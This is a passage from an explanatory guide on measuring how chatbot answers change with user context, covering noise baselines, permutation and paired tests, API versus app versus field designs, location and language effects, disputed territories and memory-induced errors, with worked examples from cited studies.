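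A permutation test guards against this bias. The tester shuffles the context labels among the answers many times and recalculates the context part for each shuffle. If the real figure is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. In the tax-year example, a shuffle has about a one in 6.5 million chance of putting all 16 answers of "5 April" in the same context. With the film lists, every shuffle gives 1 bit, the same as the real figure, so the result is not evidence that the answers vary with context.

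Lists and other long answers need a measure that recognises partial overlap. The noise baseline in its pairwise form works well here. Let $D$ be the average difference between an answer from one context and an answer from the other, and let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the baselines within each context. The context effect is then

$$\Delta = D-\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1+B_2)$$

In the tax-year example, 80% of the UK–US pairs differ. Within the UK context 34% of pairs differ, and within the US context none do. The average of these two is 17%, so $\Delta$ is $80-17=63$ percentage points. For recommendations, the difference between two answers can be measured as the share of names they don't have in common.

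Refusals can also distort the result, because a chatbot that declines to answer all 20 times has an entropy of 0, the same as one that gives 20 matching answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) therefore records chance variation as undefined, not zero, when a model gives fewer than two valid answers. For a context test, treating "declined" as a possible answer is often more useful, because a chatbot that answers one user and refuses another has shown a context effect.

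### Three ways to supply the context

A tester can state the context through an API (an interface that lets a program send requests directly to a model), invent a user, or recruit real people.

| | Statement or setting through an API | Simulated user | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | The question and one stated fact | The question and an invented profile or borrowed chat history | Whatever the product adds for a real account |
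| Changing one feature | Easy | Possible if the rest of the profile stays fixed | Hard, because accounts differ in many ways |
| Repeating the request | Cheap | Cheap, though long histories cost more | Expensive, because each repeat takes someone's time |
| Main weakness | The app may work differently | The profile may not resemble any real user | The tester can't see the full context |

The API design can cover many questions. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put 573 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They asked each question in 22 versions, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that the models produced more than 16 million answers.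 The researchers spent $33,482 on top of free credits from OpenAI and Google.

Every model's answers changed with the version of the question, with the Gemini models changing most, followed by Claude and then GPT. But Cen and colleagues compared one answer per version per day without subtracting a noise baseline. They found that Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers to unchanged questions fluctuated more from day to day than those of some other models, such as Claude 3 Haiku. Part of Gemini's apparent sensitivity may therefore be chance.

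They didn't test chatbot apps because of usage limits and because personalisation from past chats was hard to turn off at the time. Avoiding it would have meant creating new accounts every day. This leaves open whether the results apply to the apps most people use.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the app, five times each, with memory and other visible personalisation turned off. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Repeated answers to the same question also matched in being right or wrong more often through the API, 96.9% of the time compared with 94.8% in the apps.

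The researchers then added publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests. This made the API answers about as inconsistent as those from the apps but barely changed the accuracy gap. Nobody outside the companies can confirm that the app and the API use the same version of a model, so some of the gap may come from a difference between versions. An API test also can't show whether the app passes a fact to the model, only how the model uses a fact it has received.

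### Real accounts and simulated users compared

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) used all three designs on the same questions. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The sample had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in each of 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers instructed ChatGPT users to turn memory on and start a new chat for each prompt.

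Nine prompts each asked for five recommendations, on subjects such as films, haircuts, credit cards and places to eat. Two others were medical-college questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and two came from ETHICS, a test of simple moral judgements. For comparison, the researchers sent the same prompts without user context to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API at temperature 1.

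They also created three kinds of simulated user:

- **History:** a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, came before the question.
- **Retrieval:** the conversation that came before the question was one of the 100 in WildChat most similar to it.
- **Profile:** an invented description of the user came before the question.

For all nine recommendation prompts, answers varied more among real accounts than among repeated API requests by three measures: the number of different options, the share of answers that included the five most popular options, and entropy. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of API answers and 35% of answers from real accounts. Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%, respectively.

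The real accounts also produced a wider spread of answers to the MMLU questions. On one question, participants between them received all four options as answers, three of which were wrong. A question about blood pressure or DNA has the same answer for everyone, so differences in taste can't justify this spread as they might for questions about companies or haircuts.

The simulated users didn't match the real ones closely. History and Retrieval produced less variety in recommendations than the real accounts did, while Profile tended to produce more. Each profile combined a random description with five sentences about the person from another source, and nothing ensured that they fitted together. The paper's examples are a description of a village mayor and the sentence "I'm retired". Matching the amount of variety wouldn't make a simulation accurate, since it could spread its answers just as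 widely over the wrong options.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo also ran 514 MMLU questions for ten simulated History users and ten simulated Profile users. The range of scores was wider in each group than across ten plain repeats of the same test, and Gemini's score for every simulated user was below its lowest plain score. The researchers describe the variation as comparable to the 3.7 percentage points between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. This is the best-controlled part of the study because the plain repeats show how much scores vary by chance. It doesn't show whether the content of the profiles mattered, since adding any irrelevant text could have lowered the scores. A control with unrelated text of the same length would have helped settle this.

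Another of their results has no such baseline. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one History user an answer that hadn't appeared in ten plain runs. The figure for Profile was 13%. For Gemini, the figures were 25% for History and 22% for Profile. Suppose a wrong option has a 7% chance of appearing in any run, with or without a profile. It will be absent from ten plain runs but appear in at least one of ten others about a quarter of the time. Many questions probably have no such option, so chance is unlikely to account for the whole 23%. Comparing two batches of ten plain runs would have shown how much of it was due to chance.

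The field test has several limits of its own:

- **Choice of questions.** The researchers deliberately picked MMLU and ETHICS questions whose answers already varied through the API. Two unstable questions can't show how often real users get different answers on MMLU as a whole.
- **No repeats per user.** Each participant sent each prompt once, so the study can't separate differences between users from chance within one user's account. This is the split that the paired test exists to make.
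- **Several changes at once.** The real accounts differed from the API in the app's system prompt and other settings as well as in user context. A batch from new, empty accounts in the same apps would have separated the effect of the app from the effect of the user.
- **Dropouts.** Of 1,606 people who began the survey, 800 finished. Some were reluctant to log in and others found the chatbot too slow, so those who stayed may have been more regular users.
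- **Instructions not followed.** The researchers checked 50 of the chat links that participants had shared, and 32 showed the right question. Four of these 32 (13%) contained earlier conversation, although the prompt should have been in a new chat.

The drop from 93% to 35% for Tesla is far too large to be sampling error, so something about the real accounts changed the answers. The study can't show how much of the change came from personalisation. Someone repeating it could ask each participant to send a prompt three times with memory on and three times with it off. The repeats would provide a noise baseline for each person, and only the memory setting would change.

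### Pairing and clustering

To find out whether a context raises the error rate in general, a tester needs many questions, and should ask the same ones in both contexts. For each question $q$, let $d_q$ be the average score in one context minus the average score in the other, using a context-aware key. The estimated effect is the mean $\bar d$ over $n$ questions, and its standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_q (d_q-\bar d)^2}$$

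Subtracting scores within each question removes most of the variation due to difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. With unpaired scores and one answer per problem, two models must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing the scores or averaging over repeats lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing should help at least as much in a context test, where the same model answers both times and usually does poorly on the same questions.

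Miller gives a formula that a tester can use to plan the number of questions and repeats. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest detectable difference is about

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/K}{n}}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true difference from question to question, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the chance variances of a single answer's score in the two contexts, and $K$ is the number of repeats. In Miller's example, which has 198 questions, going from one repeat to ten lowers $\delta$ from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. More repeats would achieve little after that, because they don't reduce $\omega^2$.

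The formulas assume the questions are independent. Ten paraphrases of a tax question are closer to one independent question than to ten, and 13 answers from one person's account share whatever is unusual about that account. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions. It also cites a 2026 estimate by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

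A rough formula shows the size of the problem. If each of $N/m$ users gives $m$ answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two answers from the same user, the data contain about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With 800 users, 13 answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the 10,400 answers are worth about 3,100. And however many users take part, 13 questions are a small sample of what people ask chatbots.

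A field test has clusters of both kinds, because each user answers many questions and each question goes to many users. A mixed-effects model can handle both:

$$s_{quk}=\mu+\beta c_{uk}+a_q+b_q c_{uk}+g_u+\varepsilon_{quk}$$

Here $s_{quk}$ is the score of user $u$'s answer to question $q$ in condition $k$, and $c_{uk}$ is 1 if the feature under test, such as memory, is on and 0 if it is off. The average score with the feature off is $\mu$, and $\beta$ is the average context effect. The terms $a_q$ and $g_u$ adjust for easy questions and unusual accounts, $b_q$ lets the effect differ between questions, and $\varepsilon_{quk}$ is chance. Wang, Baumann and colleagues used a similar model to compare APIs and apps, with terms for the test set, the system and the question.

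For more than two contexts, such as five countries, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests all the differences together. With two contexts, it gives the same result as the paired test. Testers who examine many questions separately also need to correct for the number of tests, because at the 5% level, 100 questions with no context effect would produce about five false alarms.

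A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the context has no effect, since the test may have been too small to detect one. To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the tester should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, for example 2 percentage points, and check that the whole confidence interval for $\beta$ lies within that limit.

### Date and model version

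If a tester sends all the UK requests on Monday and all the US ones on Thursday, the effect of a model update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the country. Companies often don't announce updates, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, so a model may have changed even if its name hasn't.

The daily records of Cen and colleagues show such changes. GPT-4o's answers shifted at the start of October 2024, when OpenAI began using that name for a newer version of the model. On 3 September, answers from several GPT and Claude models had shifted together, including those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the researchers had requested a fixed, dated version. The researchers didn't identify a cause, but a change in two companies' models on the same day could have come from their own software.

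Before the slight change in September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered a question about vote shares by saying that nobody could predict them accurately. Afterwards, it apologized first and then said much the same. The researchers' automatic measure of text similarity registered this difference, though a comparison of meanings would not have.

Sending the two versions of a request close together is the best protection against an update during the test. Wang, Baumann and colleagues wrote software that opened a new chat in every app, prepared the matching API requests and, once all were ready, submitted the prompts within seconds of each other. A tester working by hand can alternate between the contexts, sending one request from each in turn, and note the times. An update halfway through will then affect both contexts about equally.

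Control questions can reveal an update the company hasn't announced. Cen and colleagues included questions whose answers shouldn't have changed during the campaign, such as the date of the election, along with items from standard maths and medicine tests. If the answers change between two dates, the tester should analyse those dates separately. In a field test that lasts several weeks, the tester can detect updates by sending the control questions every day from an empty account.

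## When location and language change the answer

To change a user's country and nothing else, a tester has to know where the chatbot gets the country from. Some chatbots use the internet connection and ignore the location that a program sends with the question. A tester who changes only the location sent with the question will then see no difference and may conclude that location doesn't affect the answer.

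### How location reaches an answer

Suppose someone in Sydney asks how much sales tax they would pay on a car. The app may send a declared location, such as "Sydney, Australia", with the question. The request's network address also shows roughly where it comes from, unless the user has a VPN, which relays traffic through a computer somewhere else. The model can then add "Australia" to its search queries, or the search engine can favour Australian pages when a query names no place. The language of the question is also a clue, and it can affect the answer even when the chatbot doesn't search.

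In October 2026, Chen and Koudas tested all of these routes except language. They wrote 300 questions in English on commercial topics such as insurance, health care and travel, none of which named a place. A hundred asked for something nearby ("best plumber near me"), a hundred had answers that depend on location ("how much is sales tax on a car"), and a hundred were not local ("best robot vacuum").

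In the first experiment, the researchers sent every question to ChatGPT with each of 19 declared cities and with no location. Fifteen cities were in the United States, and the others were London, Toronto, Sydney and Dublin. All the requests came from one network. In the second experiment, they declared no location and changed the network instead. They sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini from their own connection in Canada and through VPNs in New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They sent every request twice, and the two experiments produced 31,200 answers.

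They compared answers by the websites cited. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sites cited in two answers, their overlap is the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two answers that cite four sites each and have two in common score $2/6$, or 0.33. The localisation index is the average overlap between identical requests minus the average overlap between requests from different places:

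$$L=\bar J_{\text{identical}}-\bar J_{\text{different places}}$$

If identical requests have an average overlap of 0.50 and requests from two cities have an overlap of 0.30, $L$ is 0.20. An $L$ of 0 means location has no effect beyond chance. If the difference between two answers is measured as $1-J$, $L$ equals the context effect $\Delta$ of the paired test.

| What differed between the requests | Near me | Depends on place | Not local |
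|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: declared city, within the US | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT: declared city, different countries | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT: network, different countries | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini: network, different countries | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT used the declared location rather than the network's location, while Gemini used only the network's country. Declaring coordinates to Gemini had no effect in a pilot test, and its sources differed no more between New York and Los Angeles than between identical requests. Someone in Toronto who sets Gemini's location to Sydney would therefore still be testing what Gemini shows Canadian users.

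Gemini's sources changed with the country even for questions like the one about robot vacuums. Changes over time came to only 0.05 for these questions, too little to explain the 0.23. The search engine probably caused most of the difference, since Gemini named the country in its queries for only 4% of these answers. A mistake on a British shopping site could therefore reach users in London but not in Sydney, even though the question has nothing to do with either city.

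In ChatGPT, location affected both the queries and the search results. The model included the place in all its searches for near-me questions and in 48% of its searches for questions that depend on place. The index was 0.37 when both queries in a pair named the place, and still 0.17 when neither did. Distance made little difference. For near-me questions, the index was 0.13 for US cities less than 1,000 km apart and 0.14 for those more than 3,000 km apart, so a tester can't substitute one city for another nearby.

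When no location was declared, ChatGPT replied to 63% of near-me questions by asking for a postcode or city. When it searched anyway, its sources overlapped more with those for US cities (0.25) than with those for the other countries (0.10). By default, it seems to assume that someone asking in English is in an unspecified part of the United States.

The recommended businesses changed too. When the researchers made the same "near me" request with two different US cities declared, only 8% of the businesses named for one city were also named for the other, compared with 32% when they repeated the request for the same city. Gemini suggested No Frills, Walmart and Food Basics for the cheapest groceries from the Canadian connection, and Aldi, Lidl and Tesco from London.

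Chen and Koudas recorded the sources and businesses in the answers but didn't check whether the answers were true, so none of these figures is an error rate. Among questions that depend on place, public services showed the strongest effect, at 0.57, because the answers cited each state's own government sites. That looks like warranted variation, but a tester would still have to check whether each answer gave the right fee for the state.

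The study also used APIs and small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which may behave differently from the apps. The full-size GPT-5.4 showed slightly stronger effects than the small model in a check on 60 questions, but the study did no such check for Gemini. VPN addresses belong to data centres, so Gemini may well distinguish cities when a request comes from a home connection.

### Language as a signal of place

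A question's language is a poor guide to where the user is. French is an official language in 29 countries, and someone who writes in Korean may live in Los Angeles. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) examines what models assume about location when language is the only clue. Its test set, LocQA, has 44 questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" and "When does the fiscal year start?" Annotators translated them into 12 languages and found the right answers for 49 locales (combinations of language and country). Thirty-two models answered each question once in every language, with nothing else in the prompt.

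To measure US bias, the researchers compared how often the American answer appeared with how often it would be right by coincidence. According to the answer key, for example, the drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States, so "21" in reply to a question in Indonesian is no sign of bias. For a language $L$ with locales $C_L$, and a set of questions $Q$,

$$B_{US}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\mathbb{1}[a_{US}(q)\in M(q,L)]-\frac{1}{|Q||C_L|}\sum_{q}\sum_{c\in C_L}\mathbb{1}[a_{US}(q)=a(q,c)]$$

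Here $M(q,L)$ is the set of answers in the model's reply, $a_{US}(q)$ is the American answer, and $a(q,c)$ is the right answer in locale $c$. $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it isn't. The sum before the minus sign is the share of replies that include the American answer, and the sum after it is the share of local answers that match the American one.

Across the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with an expected 26%, for an average bias of 0.24. Bias by model ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, an open-weight model, to 0.42 for Grok 4.

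The two halves of the formula handle lists differently. A reply can list the answers for several countries, but the expected figure allows only one answer per locale. A chatbot that always replied with a complete, labelled list would include the American answer every time and score 0.74, the worst possible result at this average. Yet such a list can be a good reply when the user's country is unknown. The breakdown of the American answers by type is more informative than the total.

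| Type | Share of replies | Example | How a context-aware key would grade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: the US answer replaces the local one | 6.5% | A question in French about the date of the constitution gets 17 September 1787, the date of the US one | Wrong for a user in any of the French-speaking locales |
| Intrusion: the US answer appears beside the local one | 17.5% | A question in Korean about "my" phone code gets +82 for Korea, +1 for the US and Canada, and +81 for Japan | Right if each answer has its country's name |
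| Selection: the reply prefers a local answer that is also the US one | 8.7% | A question in Spanish about the emergency number gets "911" | Right in Mexico, wrong in Spain |
| Framing: the reply uses the US as a comparison | 1.4% | A question in Spanish about verb forms gets a comparison with English | Right if the local answer is |

Only erasure is clearly a failure to answer the question, and even then the statement can be true. The reply about the constitution named the United States, so a reader in Lyon would notice the mismatch at once. Giving "911" without naming the country is riskier for someone in Madrid because it looks like an ordinary answer. Cases of selection can't be graded without knowing the user's country, so adding the four types together would not give a hallucination rate.

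The researchers also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuning raised the US bias in every model family they tested. The models also listed more answers per reply after tuning, and this increase correlated closely with the rise in bias ($r=0.95$). Mor-Lan and colleagues argue that tuning pushes models toward more inclusive answers, but that the extra country they add is repeatedly the United States. Counting how often the lists include another foreign country, such as Japan or Britain, would show how much of the bias is specifically American and how much comes from longer lists.

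A related measure, regional bias, compares countries that share a language. It divides a country's share of the matches in the models' replies by its share in the answer key:

$$B_R(c)=\frac{P_{\text{observed}}(c)}{P_{\text{expected}}(c)}$$

A value above 1 means the country's answers appear too often. In English, the United States was over-represented, while Australia, New Zealand and South Africa were under-represented. In French, the answers favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A country with ten times as many speakers scored about 0.19 higher on average, and population accounted for 41% of the variation between countries. Someone in Sydney who doesn't share their location is therefore at a disadvantage, even when writing in a language the model handles well.

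In 18.2% of replies, the automatic judge found neither a local answer nor the American one. These replies include refusals, vague answers and off-topic answers, and a reply that only asks for the user's country would also be counted here. A model that asks often will therefore have a low US bias. Models that gave concrete answers more often tended to have a higher bias ($r=0.80$), although the ranking of models stayed broadly the same when the researchers left out the replies with no answer.

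### What happens when the question names the country

Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the test with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" The question then has a settled answer, so giving the American one instead is a factual error. More accurate models gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors ($r=0.49$ across all models, and 0.64 among those above 70% accuracy).

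The correlation suggests that American mistakes disappear more slowly than others as models improve, but better models may still make fewer of them. Suppose one model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and gives the American answer in ten of those, while another gets ten wrong and gives it in four. The American share rises from 25% to 40%, although the number falls from ten to four. The judge was also instructed to count a mention of the American answer for comparison, so some of the errors counted as American may not be substitutions.

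Naming the country helps a tester find the cause of a wrong answer. If a chatbot gives the American drinking age to a question in Hindi but the Indian one when the question names India, it has learned the Indian rule and defaulted to the wrong country. If it is wrong both times, it may not have learned the rule. Even with the country in the prompt, the leading models in the tests by Romanou and colleagues missed about a quarter of questions whose answers depend on region, so a missing rule is a common enough possibility to check for.

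### Disputed borders and names

Governments disagree about the answers to some questions, so knowing the user's country or language doesn't settle which answer is right. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) collected 251 disputed territories and asked models who each one belongs to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. In their opening example, a model assigns Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, to Spain when asked in Spanish or English and to Morocco when asked in Arabic.

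Because the answers are in dispute, the study uses a concurrence score instead of "accuracy". The score is 100 if two answers name the same country and 0 if they don't. Averaging it over all pairs of languages measures consistency without an answer key. Like the noise baseline, this method compares pairs of answers, but it compares them across languages instead of repeats and measures agreement instead of difference. The old model text-davinci-003 scored 63, compared with 44 for random answers.

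Language still affects newer models' answers about disputes. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked models about issues that included Crimea, Kashmir and the Kuril and Aegean islands. For seven disputes between countries with different languages, they asked the questions in both languages, and the model's position reversed in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Türkiye when asked in Turkish.

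Some of those reversals must be chance. The researchers asked three paraphrases of each question in each language at a high temperature and took the majority answer. They did not measure how often the majority would change if they repeated the test in the same language. On Kashmir, paraphrasing the question in English was enough to reverse most models' answers. Many of the questions also asked which side was "justified", which is a matter of judgement that an answer key can't settle.

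In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine ten times in 112 languages. Half the statements took Russia's side and half took Ukraine's, including a pair about the two countries' claims to Crimea. The score is average agreement with the Russian side minus average agreement with the Ukrainian side, on a scale from −100 to 100. It was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin.

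The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but how strongly they did so varied. The highest score, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin notes that this country has military ties with Russia and suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text could explain the overall pattern. But a model that understands a language badly will also give scores nearer to zero, because it is less able to tell the two sides' statements apart. Testing the models on uncontroversial true and false statements in the same languages would help separate these explanations.

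A chatbot's answer can depend on both the language of the question and the country where the model was developed. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tested small models from South Korea, China, Japan and the United States, along with GPT-4. On facts that differ by country, such as dialling codes, the language mattered more than the model's origin. Asked in Chinese, the American model Llama 3 8B gave the Chinese answer 53% of the time and the American one 16%. On four East Asian disputes, including the one over the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, the model's origin had more influence.

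A chatbot can also take a disputed border from a data source, in which case every user gets the same answer. Ivan Dobrovolsky, a software engineer from Ukraine, asked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for an interactive map of Europe, and all three showed Crimea as part of Russia. In an opinion piece, *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, Dobrovolsky traces this to Natural Earth, a free map database whose stated policy is to draw borders according to who actually controls the territory. Comparing the maps given to users in different countries would not reveal this choice, because the maps would all show the same border.

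### Answer keys that take a side

A question about a politically disputed subject can still have one correct answer in every language. An audit by the Policy Genome project asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda claims, such as the false claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, reports that DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of its answers in Russian but was mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian. That 29% is probably only two of seven answers, so it is a weak estimate of how often this happens. But if a chatbot repeats a false claim in Russian and not in English, it has made a factual error that depends on language, and a tester can mark the Russian answer wrong with an ordinary answer key.

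An answer key is harder to write when the dispute is about sovereignty. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. The answer key reflects one side's position. An answer passed only if it acknowledged the sovereignty of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. It failed if it contained phrases such as "province of China", so even an accurate description of Beijing's claim could fail.

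Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models were inconsistent between the languages, but 15 is the number of models that did not get a perfect score in both. At least two of those 15 were fully consistent, since Llama 3.3 70B passed the same nine questions in each language and Qwen3 Max failed all ten in both.

Another option is to drop the question. An audit of factual questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that the answer key assigned Loaita Cay, in the Spratly Islands, to Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. The researchers removed that question but kept one that places a Crimean cape in Ukraine, with a note that Russia has occupied the area since 2014. Dropping such questions makes sense in a test of general knowledge, but a test of how location changes answers needs them.

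### Local usage or one answer for everyone

The case for following local usage is strongest for names. In February 2025, after the US government renamed the Gulf of Mexico, Google Maps began showing "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico and both names to everyone else. Google's *Gulf of America name change in the U.S.* explains that the phone app determines the country from the SIM card, network and regional settings. Names are conventions, so two users can see different labels without either being misinformed about the water itself. People also need the name that their schools, forms and neighbours use. Local law may matter too. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists respect for local laws and cultural norms among the aims of adapting its models to a country.

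Ownership of a territory is different because competing claims exclude each other. Li and colleagues accept that a chatbot might adapt to cultural norms but argue that it shouldn't give people different facts about a territory because of what they may want to hear. OpenAI takes a similar position on ChatGPT, saying that localisation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". It also promises to tell users when it has removed or added content to meet legal requirements.

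Letting the question's language decide the answer would also tend to favour governments that control their press. *Cross-National Audit*, a companion to a published study of state media and language models, compares answers to about 135 political questions for each of 37 countries. The less press freedom a country has, the more often a judge found the answer in its own language more favourable to its government or institutions than the answer in English. Following the language would also misjudge many users, since a Russian speaker in Latvia isn't asking for the Russian government's view of the border just by writing in Russian.

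A single answer can also fail if the chatbot treats every claim as equally well supported. Policy Genome criticised Western chatbots for this "false balance". When asked who provoked the conflict in Ukraine, Grok replied that the question was highly contentious and depended on one's perspective. On its own, that reply is less informative than a statement that Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022.

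A chatbot can reasonably use local names as long as the user can tell what they refer to, and giving both names is safe when the user's country is unknown. For disputed territory, it is better to give every user the same answer, which a tester can grade by splitting the dispute into factual questions about who controls the place, who claims it, and whose claim other countries recognise. For Crimea, the answer key would require a reply to say that Russia has occupied the peninsula since 2014 and that most countries recognise it as part of Ukraine. Whether in Russian, Ukrainian or English, a reply would fail if it said "Crimea belongs to Russia" or only called the matter controversial. A map drawn by actual control would pass if a label explained the dispute.

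## When memory and user profiles change the answer

Besides a user's country and language, a chatbot with memory may receive dozens of other details, such as a job, an illness, a political opinion or a mistaken belief the user expressed in an earlier chat. Any of them can change an answer.

### How past chats reach the model

The language model keeps no record of a user between conversations. Software around it saves text about the user and adds some of it to later conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a list of short statements, for example that the user is vegetarian, to the system prompt at the start of each conversation. Other systems store whole chats, search them when a question arrives, and give the model only the few passages that most resemble the question. A third design condenses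 the history into a profile. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (2026) reports that companies also draw on search histories, social media feeds and code.

A memory's contents depend partly on which model wrote it. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote notes about users from the same instructions, and the researchers then swapped the notes. On a test of unwanted personalisation, both models did better with GPT-5.5's notes than with Gemini's. A tester should therefore save the memory text along with the answer if the product displays it.

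Turning memory off doesn't remove all user context. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) points out that a model can often still see the user's full name, approximate location and data on their product use. Comparing answers with memory on and off therefore measures only the effect of memory, which may be smaller than the effect of everything the chatbot knows about the user.

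### Warranted adjustments, errors and changes of emphasis

When memory changes an answer, the change can be an improvement, a mistake or neither.

| Result | Example | What grading shows |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted adjustment | A user who has mentioned being vegetarian asks for dinner ideas and gets recipes without meat | The answer suits this user better than the default one |
| Context-induced error | A user once said that their school taught them the Great Wall is visible from space with the naked eye. They ask whether it is, and the chatbot says yes | The answer is false, and the model gets it right without the memory |
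| Change of emphasis | Two voters ask how tariffs have affected the country. One answer opens with prices and the other with factory jobs | Every claim in both answers may be true |

The Great Wall example comes from *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of when memory should influence an answer. That depends on more than the memory's content. A user's love of Sydney is a good reason to suggest it for a holiday, but not to name it as the capital of Australia. A preference for short texts can shape a reply to the user but shouldn't shape a team report that has to be detailed. Some memories also go out of date because people change their minds. The tester has to write down how each memory should affect each answer before running the test, just as a context-aware key lists the right answer for each country.

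### Errors that appear only with the user's history

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, define a personalisation-induced hallucination as a wrong answer that a model gives with the user's history, to a question that it answers correctly without it. For a question $x$, a history $u$ and a right answer $y^*$, the definition is

$$\text{Hall}(x,u)=\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_y p(y\mid x,u)\neq y^*\ \wedge\ \arg\max_y p(y\mid x)=y^*\Big]$$

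Here $\arg\max_y$ picks the model's most probable answer, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. This is a context-induced error where the context is the user's history.

To measure such errors, the researchers built PFQABench, which has 1,000 questions for 500 users with long chat histories. Half the questions are personal and need the history. The other half are factual, take several steps of reasoning, and have the same answer for everyone. The researchers chose factual questions on topics similar to those in the user's past chats, but which the chats couldn't answer, because a model is most likely to confuse personal and factual questions when their topics are similar. They used half of the questions to train a correction and the rest to test it.

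Three models, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, answered the test questions with the history supplied in four different ways. Their factual scores ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%. Both extremes occurred when the software retrieved passages from past chats:

| Model, with retrieved chats | Factual questions | Factual, with correction | Personal questions | Personal, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
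| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 80.4% | 35.6% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.4% | 79.2% | 35.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.0% | 80.0% | 38.8% | 36.0% |

The correction changes the model's internal state, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The researchers first find the layer where the history most changes the probability of the right answer. They then train a small classifier to estimate, from the numbers at that layer, the risk that the history is distorting a fact. If the risk is high, the software subtracts the change that the history made, but if it is low, the software only shifts the numbers slightly towards or away from the history. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed chatbot.

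The results don't include a score for the same models with no history, which is the comparison the definition calls for. The nearest substitute is the score under a stricter version of the correction, which fully cancels the history's effect whenever the estimated risk passes a threshold. Those factual scores ranged from 58.0% to 85.6%.

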